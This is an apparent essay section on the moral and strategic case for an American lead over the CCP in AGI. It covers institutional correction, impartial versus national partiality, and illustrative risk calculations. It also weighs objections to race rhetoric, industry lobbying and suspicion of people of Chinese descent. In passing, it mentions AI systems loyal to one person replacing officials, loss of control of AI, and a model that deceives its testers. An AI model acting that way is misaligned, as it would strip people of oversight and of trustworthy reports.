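The best argument for an American lead is that Americans can find and correct their government's abuses. In 1956 the FBI began a secret programme to disrupt the Communist Party, and it later used the same methods against civil rights leaders. In 1971 activists broke into an FBI office, stole files that revealed the programme and sent them to newspapers. The Senate investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975, and in 1978 Congress required court approval for much of their wiretapping inside the country. The CCP has never allowed outsiders to examine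 its security services in this way.

However, that correction took 22 years. In an intelligence explosion, a president might gain a decisive strategic advantage long before a similar investigation finished. Courts can sometimes act faster. Lin first ruled against the government in March, about a month after Trump's order, but by December the courts still had not settled the dispute.

The correction also depended on people willing to act. Reporters need insiders who will talk to them, and judges need officials who will carry out their orders. A president who loses an election has to leave because soldiers and civil servants start to obey the winner. If AI systems loyal to one person had replaced those people, courts might still issue rulings and newspapers report them, but nobody would have to act on them.

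America's ability to change presidents is reassuring only if it would survive someone gaining a decisive strategic advantage. If it would not, the president in office at that time could matter more than the country's two-century record of elections. The political system would still help determine who that president was and whether Congress had put safeguards in place beforehand.

How much this should worry us depends on what we compare it with. In the earlier example, China's project had an expected value of 9 if a CCP-led future was worth only 10, while the less careful American project had a 50 percent chance of reaching an open future worth 100. Suppose that permanent rule by a small American group would also be worth 10. The American project would still be better if American institutions had more than a 9 percent chance of surviving. If the group were much crueller than the CCP, and its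 rule were worth −20, the institutions would need about a 32 percent chance.

Someone who thinks a CCP-led future would be very bad can therefore have serious doubts about American democracy and still prefer an American lead. But if a CCP-led future is worth 60, a lead for China's more careful project would be better even if American institutions were certain to survive. The disagreement about America matters less here than the disagreements about the CCP and about which country would keep control of its AI.

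These calculations assume that one country will dominate the other. Another commenter on *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* thinks people can very rarely choose which country that is, and more often can affect only whether China reaches AGI 3 to 6 months or 6 to 12 months after America. If China were close behind, it could limit what an American president did to the rest of the world, even if American courts and voters could no longer restrain him. But it would also give him a reason to hurry, to bring AI companies under his control and to demand robots that never refuse an order. A long lead would remove that excuse, but if he seized power anyway, there might be no other country strong enough to resist him.

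## What impartial morality says about preventing a CCP lead

An American can want the United States ahead for everyone's sake or for Americans' sake. Either reason could lead her to support the same chip controls, but how much danger is worth accepting to win can depend on which reason she has.

### What governments owe to foreigners

Impartial reasoning counts everyone's interests equally, whatever their nationality, while national partiality gives extra weight to one's own country or fellow citizens. Goodin (1988), in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, finds the impartial idea in both main traditions of modern moral philosophy. Utilitarians count each person's welfare equally, and followers of Immanuel Kant hold that we owe every person the same respect.

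Impartiality does not require a government to spend as much on Kenyans as on its own people. Goodin compares states to doctors in a hospital, where patients do better if each has a particular doctor than if every doctor divides her time equally among all of them. He argues that borders likewise give each government responsibility for certain people. American officials therefore have the job of looking after Americans, even though Americans matter no more than anyone else.

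Goodin argues that people whose government can't or won't protect them are the responsibility of all states, just as a hospital patient left without a doctor by a clerical error is the responsibility of the whole staff. He also thinks it is wrong for a state to press its own citizens' claims hard at the expense of people who have no advocate. Kenya's government can speak for Kenyans, but it has almost no influence over a race between the United States and China, and future generations have no government at all. So on Goodin's view, neither country could justify ignoring these people by saying that someone else was looking after them.

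Goodin's view also gives other countries some responsibility for Uyghurs, whose own government persecutes them, though he was thinking mainly of refugees who need a home. He warns against pushing aside a lifeguard who is already doing the job, unless the lifeguard is clearly and grossly incompetent. Other countries therefore have a reason to care what the Party would do to Uyghurs with powerful AI, but it doesn't follow that they may take over governing China.

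McMahan, in *The Limits of National Partiality*, thinks efficiency can't fully explain why we should favour some people over others. Parents don't look after their own children merely because it is a sensible division of labour. He argues that all people can have equal worth even though our relationships give us extra reasons to help some of them. He doubts that sharing a language or culture is enough to create a special duty to help someone. But people in the same country cooperate in many ways, and their country gives them much of what makes a decent life possible, so McMahan thinks they owe it something in return.

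Nussbaum (1994), in *Patriotism and Cosmopolitanism*, is closer to pure impartiality. She starts from the Greek philosopher Diogenes, who called himself a citizen of the world, and thinks our first loyalty should be to the world. *Why Democracy Needs Patriotism*, a reply in Boston Review, objects that free societies need patriotism because they depend on the willing support of their citizens. A cosmopolitan could accept this argument, because it gives people in every free country a reason to love their own. *Patriotism for Cosmopolitans*, another reply in Boston Review, treats cosmopolitanism as a moral principle and patriotism as part of a person's identity. A person could then feel deeply American and still judge AI policy by its effects on everyone.

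MacIntyre (1984), in *Is Patriotism a Virtue?*, thinks the conflict between patriotism and impartial morality is more fundamental. If two communities each need the same land to survive, impartial morality would divide it in a way that counted each person equally, while patriotism might require each community to fight for all of it. Unlike the land, a decisive strategic advantage can't be divided, because only one country can have it. A patriot would want it for his own country and would not need to show that this was best for humanity.

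MacIntyre considers both moralities dangerous and does not say which is right. Patriotism puts some things beyond criticism, while impartial morality can weaken loyalties that a country needs, such as a soldier's willingness to fight without first deciding whether each war is just. However, his patriot is loyal to the nation as a long historical project, not to whichever government is in power. An American patriot could therefore oppose a race that he thought would ruin his country, and a Chinese patriot could oppose the Party.

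### Favouring an outcome without favouring a country

MacIntyre distinguishes patriots from people who support their country because it stands for some great ideal. In the First World War, the German sociologist Max Weber supported Germany for the sake of its culture, and his French counterpart Émile Durkheim supported France for the sake of civilisation. If Durkheim's reason was good, a Brazilian had as much reason as a Frenchman to support France.

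A preference isn't biased merely because it favors one country. Impartial morality allows someone to prefer an American lead in AI because it would be better for everyone, including Chinese people, but not just because the winners would be American.

The impartial argument for preventing a CCP lead has five premises:

1. Everyone's interests count equally, whatever their nationality.
2. Whoever leads in AGI may be able to shape the future for people everywhere.
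3. A future led by the CCP would be worse for people as a whole, including people in China, than what would probably happen otherwise.
4. Some policy would make a CCP lead less likely, and this would do more good than all the costs and risks of the policy would do harm.
5. The policy would not violate anyone's rights.

If all five premises are true, there is a good impartial reason to adopt that policy. Most of the dispute about the CCP concerns the third premise, and most of the dispute about racing concerns the fourth. The fourth premise might be true of chip controls but false of racing, so a person can accept the whole argument and still oppose a race.

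A simple test for an impartial reason is whether someone from neither country could accept it. Higher profits for American companies would give a nurse in Nairobi no reason to care who wins. The risk that an AI police force could keep a dictator in power forever would give her a reason, if the dictator's power might reach Kenya or if she cares about people in China. But an argument can pass this test and still be wrong. The nurse might agree that a permanent dictatorship would be terrible and still doubt that an American president would be any safer.

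An opinion poll can't serve as the test, because even outsiders might have partial reasons for their views. A Pole might fear Russia, for example, and a Pakistani might dislike American foreign policy. A person in Chengdu should also be able to accept the argument. She may not want her country to lose influence, but she could still agree that she would be worse off if nobody could ever replace her rulers.

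Another way to check whether someone's reasons are impartial is to ask whether she would be just as pleased if Japan, a group of democracies or a joint project with strong safeguards kept the Party from dominating the world. If she would accept only an American victory, she needs some further reason. An impartial person should also want firm limits on what an American government could do with its lead. And she would have trouble accepting Amodei's proposal to share the benefits of AI with countries that support his coalition. Withholding medicines from other countries might be defensible for a while as a way to win them over, but not permanently, because patients there need the medicines just as much.

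### How much risk would be worth taking

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a future led by the United States would be worth 80, one led by the CCP 50, and one after a loss of control 0. If the United States doesn't race, there is a 10 percent chance of losing control. If people keep control, the United States has a 70 percent chance of leading and the CCP has a 30 percent chance. Racing raises that 70 percent chance to 90 percent, but it may also make a loss of control more likely.

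If America doesn't race and people keep control, the future is worth 71 on average (70 percent of 80 plus 30 percent of 50). People have a 90 percent chance of keeping control in that case, so the expected value of not racing is 63.9. If America races and people keep control, the future is worth 77 on average. Racing is therefore better only if its chance of losing control is below about 17 percent, since 83 percent of 77 is about 63.9.

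The limit changes with the value of a CCP-led future:

| Value of a CCP-led future | Racing is better only if the chance of losing control stays below |
|---|---|
| 80 | 10% |
| 50 | 17% |
| 10 | 27% |
| 0 | 30% |
| −100 | 62% |

If the two futures are equally good, racing isn't worth any extra risk. If a CCP-led future is no better than losing control, racing is worth up to 20 percentage points of extra risk. Only someone who thinks a CCP-led future would be much worse than losing control should accept the enormous risk in the last row.

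This calculation doesn't depend on why someone chose a number. A person who counts everyone equally might rate a CCP-led future at 10 because she expects it to stop moral progress forever. A person who cares only about Americans might also rate it at 10, because Americans would lose their freedom. Both should accept a race with up to a 27 percent chance of losing control.

National interest and impartial morality can also lead to different conclusions. Suppose an American-led future would be worth 80 to everybody, while a CCP-led future would be worth 10 to Americans and 52 to other people. Americans are only about 4 percent of humanity, so the average value of a CCP-led future is still about 50. Someone who counts everyone equally should accept up to a 17 percent chance of losing control, while someone who counts only Americans should accept up to 27 percent. If racing raised that chance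 to 20 percent, it would be in America's national interest but morally wrong.

Milder partiality makes less difference. If someone in this example counted each American ten times as much as each foreigner, a CCP-led future would be worth about 40 and the limit would be just under 20 percent. So even an American who strongly favors her own country should usually want nearly the same limit as an impartial person, unless she cares very little about foreigners or thinks Americans would suffer far more than everyone else.

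The example may make racing look better than it is, because it assumes that a race would not affect how good an American-led future would be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that reckless development could lock in bad values even without a loss of control. If hurrying lowered the value of an American-led future from 80 to 75, and a CCP-led one was still worth 50, the limit would fall from 17 percent to about 12 percent. If hurrying lowered the value to 70, racing would be a mistake even if it did not make a loss of control more likely.

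The example also leaves out China's response. If China sped up too, and America's chance of leading rose only to 80 percent, the limit would be about 14 percent.

### Does a case against racing from self-interest settle the moral question?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that their arguments against racing from self-interest also defeat the moral case for racing, and there are good reasons to agree. A nuclear war or a loss of control would kill people in countries that had nothing to gain from an American victory. If the risk is too high for Americans, who would get most of the benefits of winning, it is probably too high for Kenyans. Two of their other arguments apply equally to both cases. If AGI doesn't let its owner dominate anyone, winning benefits both America and the world much less. And if American racing provokes China to race, everybody is worse off.

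But a country can rightly act against its own interests. A government that sends soldiers to stop a genocide abroad may gain nothing from it. Similarly, a race could be bad for Americans and still be right if a CCP victory would be much worse for other people than for Americans.

Suppose Americans could live fairly comfortably in a CCP-led future, so they value it at 60 and an American-led one at 80. In the earlier example, national self-interest would justify a race only if the chance of losing control stayed below about 15 percent. An impartial person who also counts Chinese dissidents and the many people who may live in later centuries might value the CCP-led future at 10, so her limit would be 27 percent. At a 20 percent risk, racing would be against America's interest but morally right, the opposite of the previous result.

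Whether the moral case for preventing a CCP lead is weaker than the national one depends on who would lose most from such a lead. An argument from American self-interest does not necessarily resolve concerns about lock-in and the distant future.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's scores leave out how much worse extinction might be than a rival's dominance, but an impartial person has to count this. Extinction would be far worse for everyone except a government that cared only about its own survival, which might regard it as no worse than conquest. Under a Chinese victory, billions of people would still be alive, and their descendants might eventually be free.

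### When both governments put their own citizens first

Even if both governments are partial and see nothing wrong with that, they can still fail by their own standards. In *Is common-sense morality self-defeating?*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1979) calls a moral theory self-defeating if doing what we think we ought to do makes us worse at achieving our moral aims.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes two parents who can't communicate. Each can save her own child from some harm or save the other's child from a slightly greater harm. Say that each child is about to break an arm and a leg, and each parent can save either her own child's arm or the other child's leg. If both parents save their own child's arm, both children break a leg. If both save the other child's leg, both children break only an arm, which is less bad. But whatever the other parent does, each parent's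 own child is better off if she saves his arm. So if both parents do what most people think a parent should do, both children end up worse off.

Parfit thinks governments face similar problems because most of them believe they should put their own citizens first. Suppose racing makes a country's citizens 10 points safer, because its rival is less likely to dominate it, but makes the rival's citizens 15 points less safe. Whatever China does, an American official who wants to protect Americans does better by racing. A Chinese official can reason the same way about Chinese people. If both countries race, each country's people end up 5 points less safe than if neither had raced.

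This is the prisoner's dilemma again, but neither official is selfish. Each might be willing to die for her country. More public-spirited leaders would not change the result if they served only their own citizens.

Parfit suggests revising ordinary morality so that people would ideally stop giving priority to their special loyalties when everyone's doing so would make everyone's loved ones worse off. Poor fishermen who are emptying the sea, for example, should each catch less, provided that enough others do the same for the scheme to help the children of those who join. With only two countries, "enough" means both. So Parfit's rule would require America to hold back if it expected China to do so, but not if it expected China to race. Anything that gave each government good evidence of the other's restraint would therefore matter morally as well as practically.

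Parfit's argument assumes that each side's choice doesn't affect the other's. But governments watch each other, and if American restraint made Chinese restraint more likely, an official who cared only about Americans would have even more reason to hold back. The argument also assumes that both sides can get more of what they want by cooperating. Two governments can both keep their people safe, but they can't both dominate the world, so if each wants dominance, restraint on both sides would not give both of them more of what they want.

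Adams (1989) strongly disagrees with Parfit's claim that ordinary morality fails on its own terms, and with his conclusion that ethics should become more impersonal. One can also doubt that a morality has to produce good results for a whole group. Perhaps a parent should save her own child and regret that the other parent did the same. This is easier to accept for two parents in an emergency than for two governments that have years to talk.

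Impartial moral theories give everyone the same aim, so if the American and Chinese governments cared equally about all people and agreed about the facts, neither would have a reason to work against the other. But two impartial governments might still race if each were convinced that humanity would do better under its own leadership. Their main problem would then be how much to trust their own judgement.

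### Judging one's own side

People have often claimed that their country's cause was humanity's cause. MacIntyre recalls that Robespierre, a leader of the French Revolution, said this about France and the Rights of Man, and that many Fourth of July speakers made similar claims for the United States. MacIntyre thinks claims about the best interests of mankind are usually debatable at best and "cloudy rhetoric" at worst. But he makes an exception for a few causes, such as the defeat of Nazi Germany.

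It takes very little to make people favour their own group. McMahan describes experiments in which researchers told people that they belonged to a group that overestimated the number of dots on a screen. These people then favoured others in their group, even if the researchers had made up the grouping. A shared language and history can surely create a stronger bias.

McMahan also points out that people learn from their national culture to admire the qualities it gives them. An American might think free speech is very important because she grew up in the United States, while a Chinese official who grew up hearing about the dangers of disorder might sincerely believe the world would be safer with the Party in charge. Their upbringing doesn't make either of them wrong, but each should look for evidence that could convince someone who grew up elsewhere.

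If Chinese leaders announced that their victory would be better for all humanity, and that they would therefore accept a 17 percent chance of losing control of AI to win, most Americans would be outraged. An American who supports a similar gamble by her own government needs better evidence, not just more confidence, that her side's victory would be good.

She can also allow for bias in her numbers. Suppose she puts a CCP-led future at 10 and an American one at 80, but suspects half the difference comes from loyalty to her country. She should then put the CCP-led future at 45, which lowers her limit for the risk of losing control from 27 percent to about 18 percent. The same loyalty might make her think American engineers are more careful than they are, so she should also be cautious about her estimate of the risk.

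Bias can also run the other way, since someone anxious not to seem nationalistic may ignore good evidence of what the Party does to people. Being impartial doesn't mean treating two governments as equally good, and an impartial person in 1940 should certainly have wanted Germany to lose.

A universal ideal doesn't stop people from doing terrible things either. *Spheres of Affection*, a reply to Nussbaum in Boston Review, blames the crimes of the twentieth century on both "perverted patriots and perverted cosmopolitans", with fascism as its example of the first and communism under Lenin and Mao as its example of the second. A government that says it must win for everyone's sake may feel entitled to ask for more sacrifices than one that admits it is protecting its own people.

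### Being unsure what is good

Two impartial people who agree about everything the CCP would do might still disagree about how bad a CCP lead would be, because one cares mostly about comfort and the other about moral progress.

Someone who can't decide between these views might put a CCP-led future at 50 or at 10 and give each number an even chance. The average is 30, which would make the limit in the example about 22 percent. However, this assumes that a point means the same thing in both moral views, which is hard to justify. The assumption is even harder to justify for someone who doesn't know whether she may favour her own country, because she has to compare what is good for Americans with what is good for everyone.

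If people may be wrong about morality, they also have a reason to avoid irreversible outcomes. These include losing control of AI and permanent rule by the CCP or by a small group of Americans. Someone unsure what a good future looks like should therefore take all three risks seriously. She might support keeping the CCP from a decisive advantage and still oppose giving one to America.

### People who never agreed to the risk

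About four in five people live in neither the United States nor China. They have no vote in either country, but they would suffer from a war or a loss of control just as Americans and Chinese would.

Goodin shows that governments must sometimes treat foreigners better than their own citizens. Under international law, a state may draft its own citizens into the army, but not foreigners. It may also dam a river or let a factory pollute the air if this hurts only its own people, but not if it harms people across the border.

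One of Goodin's examples is especially close to AI. When he was writing, American law limited the liability of a nuclear power station's operators to $560 million per accident. He says that if a reactor in Detroit had partly melted down and polluted Canada, international law would not have recognised that limit for Canadian victims. A state can ask its own citizens to make sacrifices for arrangements that benefit them all, but Canadians had not joined this one. Indonesians likewise have not joined an American race to AGI.

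This objection is hard to dismiss because, at the 17 percent limit, racing adds 7 percentage points to the chance of losing control. If a loss of control killed everyone, that added risk would amount to about 570 million expected deaths, most of them outside the United States and China.

Supporters of a race can fairly answer that these people haven't agreed to live under the CCP either. If America held back and China used AGI to dominate the world, Indonesians would suffer from a decision they had no part in. A rule that nobody may create any risk without everyone's consent would also forbid power stations and air travel.

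This answer shows that consent can't be an absolute requirement, but it doesn't make consent irrelevant. Ordinary risks are small, and people on both sides of a border often share the benefits and agree on rules. A race would impose a much larger risk, without agreed rules, to prevent something that might not happen. If America could get most of the same protection from chip controls or an agreement, it would be very hard to justify the extra danger to an Indonesian.

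### What a better outcome does not permit

An act can be wrong even if it would lead to a better result. Most people think it would be wrong for a surgeon to kill one healthy person to give their organs to five others.

McMahan uses a similar case to show how far partiality can go. A parent may buy her own child an expensive present even if the money would do more good elsewhere. She may also save her own child from drowning when she could have saved two strangers. But she may not kill an innocent child for organs that her own two children need to live. McMahan expects the limits on partiality toward fellow citizens to be stricter, because their ties are weaker than those within a family.

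By this standard, refusing to sell advanced chips is the easiest policy to justify. It mostly withholds a benefit, and people have a lot of freedom in choosing whom to benefit. It may still slow medical research in China, and an impartial person has to count that harm. Racing is harder to justify because it puts bystanders in danger. Bombing a Chinese data centre in peacetime would kill people who had attacked nobody, so it would need a much stronger defence than either.

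A defender of national partiality can reply that killing for organs is the wrong comparison. *Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War* argues that some relationships give us special reasons only in certain situations. A teacher, for example, should give her own pupils extra help with their schoolwork but doesn't have to leave them her money. Loyalty to fellow citizens might work the same way, and justify things in war that it could not justify elsewhere. If a race to AGI is a kind of national defence, perhaps a government may put its own people first.

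But defending a country usually means using force against an attacker, and most of the people a race endangers are not attacking anyone. The Chinese government could claim the same permission. If each government may risk a global catastrophe to protect its own people, the two governments are in the same position as Parfit's two parents.

Many people think that even strict moral limits give way when the stakes are high enough, so that someone may kill one innocent person to save a million. If a CCP-led future would have a value of −100, its opponents might say that the usual limits no longer apply. But the officials deciding this would also be the ones who estimated how bad defeat would be, and they would be judging their own country's cause.

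## Objections to treating AI safety as a national contest

An American may have good impartial reasons to keep the CCP from dominating the world, and still do harm by describing this as a contest with China. Critics of that language think it could start a race that China isn't yet running, help companies avoid regulation and expose people of Chinese descent to suspicion. Some people who work on AI safety also think it has led people in their field to reason badly.

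### Talk of a race can start one

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) treats talk about a race as a danger separate from the race itself. According to McInerney's summary in *How does AI reproduce and reinvent old nationalist projects?*, the paper warns that a "winner takes all mentality" could lead developers to act irresponsibly, make rival governments trust each other even less, and lead one of them to launch cyberattacks or target the other's AI researchers.

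The trust dilemma described earlier shows how rhetoric alone could start a race. On Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final scores, a country should hold back when it sees more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. Suppose Chinese leaders put that chance at 40 percent, then lower it to 30 percent after a year of American speeches about dominance. They should now race, although nobody has built a better model or a new data centre. American officials could then cite the Chinese programme as proof that they had been right.

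Similarly, in the late 1950s, American officials and politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. In fact, the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the Americans had dozens, but the claim helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency and gave the government a reason for a huge military build-up.

Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. He writes, in a passage Amadori and colleagues quote, that the idea of the two countries racing to dominate the world started as a fiction and in important ways still is one. He thinks the real race to AGI is between companies, most of them American. His warning about a self-fulfilling prophecy holds only if he is at least partly right about China, because America can't provoke a race that China has already joined, although it could still speed that race up.

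There is a little direct evidence of the effect in China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House published its 2025 plan. The plan's first line describes a race for "global dominance", and a Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. We can't infer from one remark at a conference what China's leaders decided. But if American talk does push China to race, it would probably begin by weakening the people there who argue for safety rules.

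US Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI at a 2026 event with two Chinese scientists. Critics accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials", and Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard. Yet by September the American and Chinese governments had agreed to regular talks about AI, so describing AI as a race can make cooperation harder without preventing it.

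In international relations, "securitisation" means turning a political question into a security threat. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, traces that narrative largely to this process. Critics of "AGI realism", Aschenbrenner's name for his own outlook, add that a country has some choice about what to treat as a threat. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, many Americans were alarmed that it was Chinese and paid less attention to the fact that anyone in the world could download it. A rule against releasing the most dangerous models for anyone to download would have applied to American companies too, so Chinese leaders would have had less reason to see it as hostile.

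Defenders of the race framing can reply that governments pay more attention to actions than to speeches, and that China would resent the chip controls even if no American had ever mentioned a race. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which tighter controls lead a cornered China to look for leverage, perhaps around Taiwan. China announced in 2017 that it wanted to become a world leader in AI by 2030, and Transformer identifies that plan as the origin of American fears of losing a race. Chinese leaders might eventually race simply because AI had become so valuable.

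American words and actions have not always matched. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. American speeches suggested the opposite. American rhetoric probably matters most if Chinese leaders are undecided, and nobody outside their circle knows whether they are. But giving up a slogan is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up chip controls or delaying a model, so it could be worthwhile even if the effect is small.

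### The story is useful to companies

Samm Sacks described "an open secret in DC" to Transformer: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". *When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors that Transformer's article draws on, traces the technology industry's use of the China argument over nearly a decade.

Some companies used the idea of a national contest to sell to the government. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. His company won a $249 million deal with the Pentagon in 2022. Palantir, whose chief executive Alex Karp warned that either "we" or China and Russia would own AI, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon might have bought their software anyway, so these contracts don't prove that the warnings worked. The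 Intercept (2019) reported that Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, wanted an American AI programme modelled on the nuclear arms race.

Others used it for quite different purposes:

| Who | The argument about China | The aim |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman of OpenAI, 2017 | China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions of dollars in government funding |
| Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, 2018 | Restrictions would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones | Freedom to develop technologies such as facial recognition |
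| A campaign paid for by the investors Andreessen Horowitz, 2024 | California's bill SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI" | Defeat of a bill that required safety tests |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Democratic AI must prevail over the CCP's | Faster data-centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules |
| Nvidia | America wins by sharing its technology with the world | Fewer limits on chip exports |
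| Anthropic | China could overtake America if it built powerful AI first | Stricter limits on chip exports |

Nvidia and Anthropic both want America to win the AI race, but they draw opposite conclusions about selling chips to China. The goal of winning therefore does very little to determine which policy is right, and a company can invoke it for whatever policy it already wanted. OpenAI's 2025 submission to the White House mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every proposal.

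The argument that America must beat China is especially convenient against regulation because both American parties accept it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Senate hearing in May 2025 at which a senior Republican and a senior Democrat both said they wanted to beat China, while Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, warned that China would win if America hobbled itself with "unnecessary regulations", according to TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*. His warning doesn't help anyone decide which regulations are necessary. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, his main stated complaint was that it singled out the largest models whether or not they were used for anything risky, so it is hard to know how much the warnings about China mattered.

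The China argument can be true even if AI companies profit from it. It has also sometimes led to policies the industry didn't want. The chip controls of October 2022 cost Nvidia sales, and a trade group representing Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has opposed tighter controls.

People with no shares in weapons companies have also spread the race story. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about global catastrophes, funded RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. People from these circles, many of whom sincerely feared AGI, helped shape the Biden administration's chip policy. The same foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is Transformer's main funder, as Transformer discloses, so its money has supported both the race story and Transformer's investigation of it.

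A speaker's interests matter most when nobody else can check the claim. Altman told intelligence officials in 2017 about a secret Chinese project, and one of them later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry's lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat. The sensible response is to ask for evidence, and then ask whether the proposed policy would make a CCP lead less likely. Denying China advanced chips plausibly would, but it is much less clear that cancelling a safety test would, especially if Chinese companies can copy the untested model.

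### Suspicion of people of Chinese descent

McInerney uses the term "AI nationalism" for the belief that a country's supremacy depends on AI. She worries that Americans who talk about a contest with China often stop distinguishing China's government from its people and culture. She connects this to the "Yellow Peril", an old Western fear of invasion or domination by East Asians. She explicitly refuses to defend the Chinese government, whose persecution of Uyghurs she calls violent.

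The peer-reviewed article *Yellow Techno-Peril* collects claims that attribute differences between American and Chinese AI to religion or culture. In 2023 an American general, Richard Moore, defended the ethics of his country's military AI by saying that America was a "Judeo-Christian society" with a moral compass, and that "not everybody" had one. A journalist who worked with a national commission on AI attributed China's advantage partly to Confucius, whose influence supposedly made Chinese people surprisingly docile about surveillance. Taiwan shares this heritage and holds free elections, which is a good reason to doubt that explanation.

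The article also describes what such fears have led to. In 1982, when many Americans blamed Japanese carmakers for lost jobs, two men from the car industry beat Vincent Chin, a Chinese American draftsman, to death in Detroit.

The China Initiative is closer to the present dispute. The Justice Department started it in 2018 to catch people who stole American trade secrets for China. That year the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, described China as a "whole-of-society" threat. *MIT Technology Review* later found that the programme had grown to include almost any case with a connection to China, and that 88 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. Prosecutors arrested the MIT engineer Gang Chen in January 2021 for allegedly hiding his links with China, and dropped the charges a year later. The department ended the programme in 2022. Matthew Olsen, the official in charge, said he had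 seen no bias in its decisions but admitted that the programme had created a harmful perception of bias.

The 88 percent figure alone does not prove discrimination. If the Chinese state recruits mainly people with family or friends in China, even a fair investigation would find many defendants of Chinese heritage. It is more worrying that the programme grew to cover scientists who forgot to declare Chinese grants, because that is not spying. The programme also had little to do with AGI, so it is evidence about contests with China in general, and an AI race might turn out differently.

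Suspicion can also weaken a country by driving away its scientists. In 1950 American officials accused Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, of being a communist. They restricted his movements for five years and then let him leave for China, where he led the missile programme. An AI company that frightens away its Chinese researchers could likewise lose them to competing laboratories in China. China also discourages contact. Amadori and colleagues cite a Reuters report that it has told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States.

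Chinese spying is real, however, and laboratories need protection from it. Much of that protection doesn't depend on anyone's ancestry. A company can limit how many people are able to copy a trained model, record who opens it and require two people to approve any transfer. These measures would also stop an American employee bribed by China, whom a company would miss if it watched only its Chinese staff.

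This objection can go too far. The opinion column *The China AI panic misses what history keeps teaching us* (QOSHE, 2026) mocks Amodei for saying that selling advanced chips to China is "like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". It compares his warning to a story about Fu Manchu, the Chinese villain of old thrillers. Amodei may be exaggerating, but his warning is about what a government could do with the chips, and he could say the same about Russia.

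### Confusion among people who work on AI safety

In an online discussion among people interested in AI safety, a reader objected to an essay that mentioned in passing the need to deploy AI "to beat China". The reader, who was apparently from Norway and had friends in China, did not want to be included in the essay's "we". But he would have accepted a plain statement that Xi must not become a "god-emperor".

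Another reader answered that AGI should reflect the best values people have now, which he thought were liberal. He thought an organisation in the free world, including Europe and Taiwan, was more likely to build such a system than one in China, because developers put values into an AI when they choose its objective. He wasn't sure how large the difference would be, since the American government also uses AI in oppressive ways. He also thought liberal values needed improvement, because they seldom extend to animals.

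The Norwegian reader said he would strongly prefer that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis (the head of Google DeepMind) or Elon Musk have the most influence over AGI, rather than Xi. So the two readers largely agreed about the outcome but disagreed about how to describe it. The Norwegian reader compared "I hope China doesn't develop AI before the US" to calling Russia evil for invading Ukraine, when one could just blame Putin.

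Many people would agree that America should beat China, but fewer would agree that Musk or Altman should have the most influence over the most powerful technology in history. Framing the race as a contest between countries lets people avoid asking who in America would hold the power, which is one of the hardest questions in the dispute.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, distinguishes a "competition frame", in which it matters most who builds AGI, from a "caution frame", in which it matters most whether they build it in a rush. Both are reasonable, but he warns that most people will drift into the competition frame and neglect the other. If testers found signs that a new model had deceived them, someone focused on caution would ask what is wrong with the model, while someone focused on competition might first ask how far behind China is.

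The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) argues that the fear of losing control of AI and the fear of China lead to opposite policies. People with the first fear want slower development and global action, while people with the second want faster development and see safety rules as obstacles. This is too simple, because the United States can use chip controls to hold China back without speeding up its own development. But someone who holds both fears still has to decide which should take priority when they conflict, and anyone who adopts the slogan "beat China" has already put the fear of China first.

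In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials in an AI race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind. Yet Wang also bought a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* the day after Trump's inauguration to say that America "Must Win the AI War". He evidently sees the danger, which suggests that understanding it does not stop people from using such language.

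Another objection is that people write about "China" as if it were a single actor. In August 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, wrote in its newsletter that China had tried to keep its access to chips by smuggling them, buying chips just under the legal limit and investing in its own industry. An AI safety researcher replied that smugglers, private companies and the government had each done some of these things, for different reasons, and that Nvidia, an American company, had made the chips just under the limit. He added that Google and Microsoft care much more about each other's chips than about those of Alibaba, their Chinese competitor.

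Talking about "the US" and "China" as if each were a single person can lead to mistakes. Several American companies are competing with one another, so a six-month American lead over China doesn't mean that the American government could decide to use two of those months for safety. A company that paused for two months might lose its place to another American company. The shorthand also makes it easy to miss agreements that would benefit both populations.

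Other readers defended describing the race in national terms. One pointed out that governments have shaped the chip industry from the start. The American military and space programme bought many of the earliest chips, and Taiwan's government provided half the money to start TSMC, which now makes most of the world's advanced ones. Another said that people who talk about an American lead mean that Google pays American taxes, obeys American laws and would probably help America in a war, not that Google is the government.

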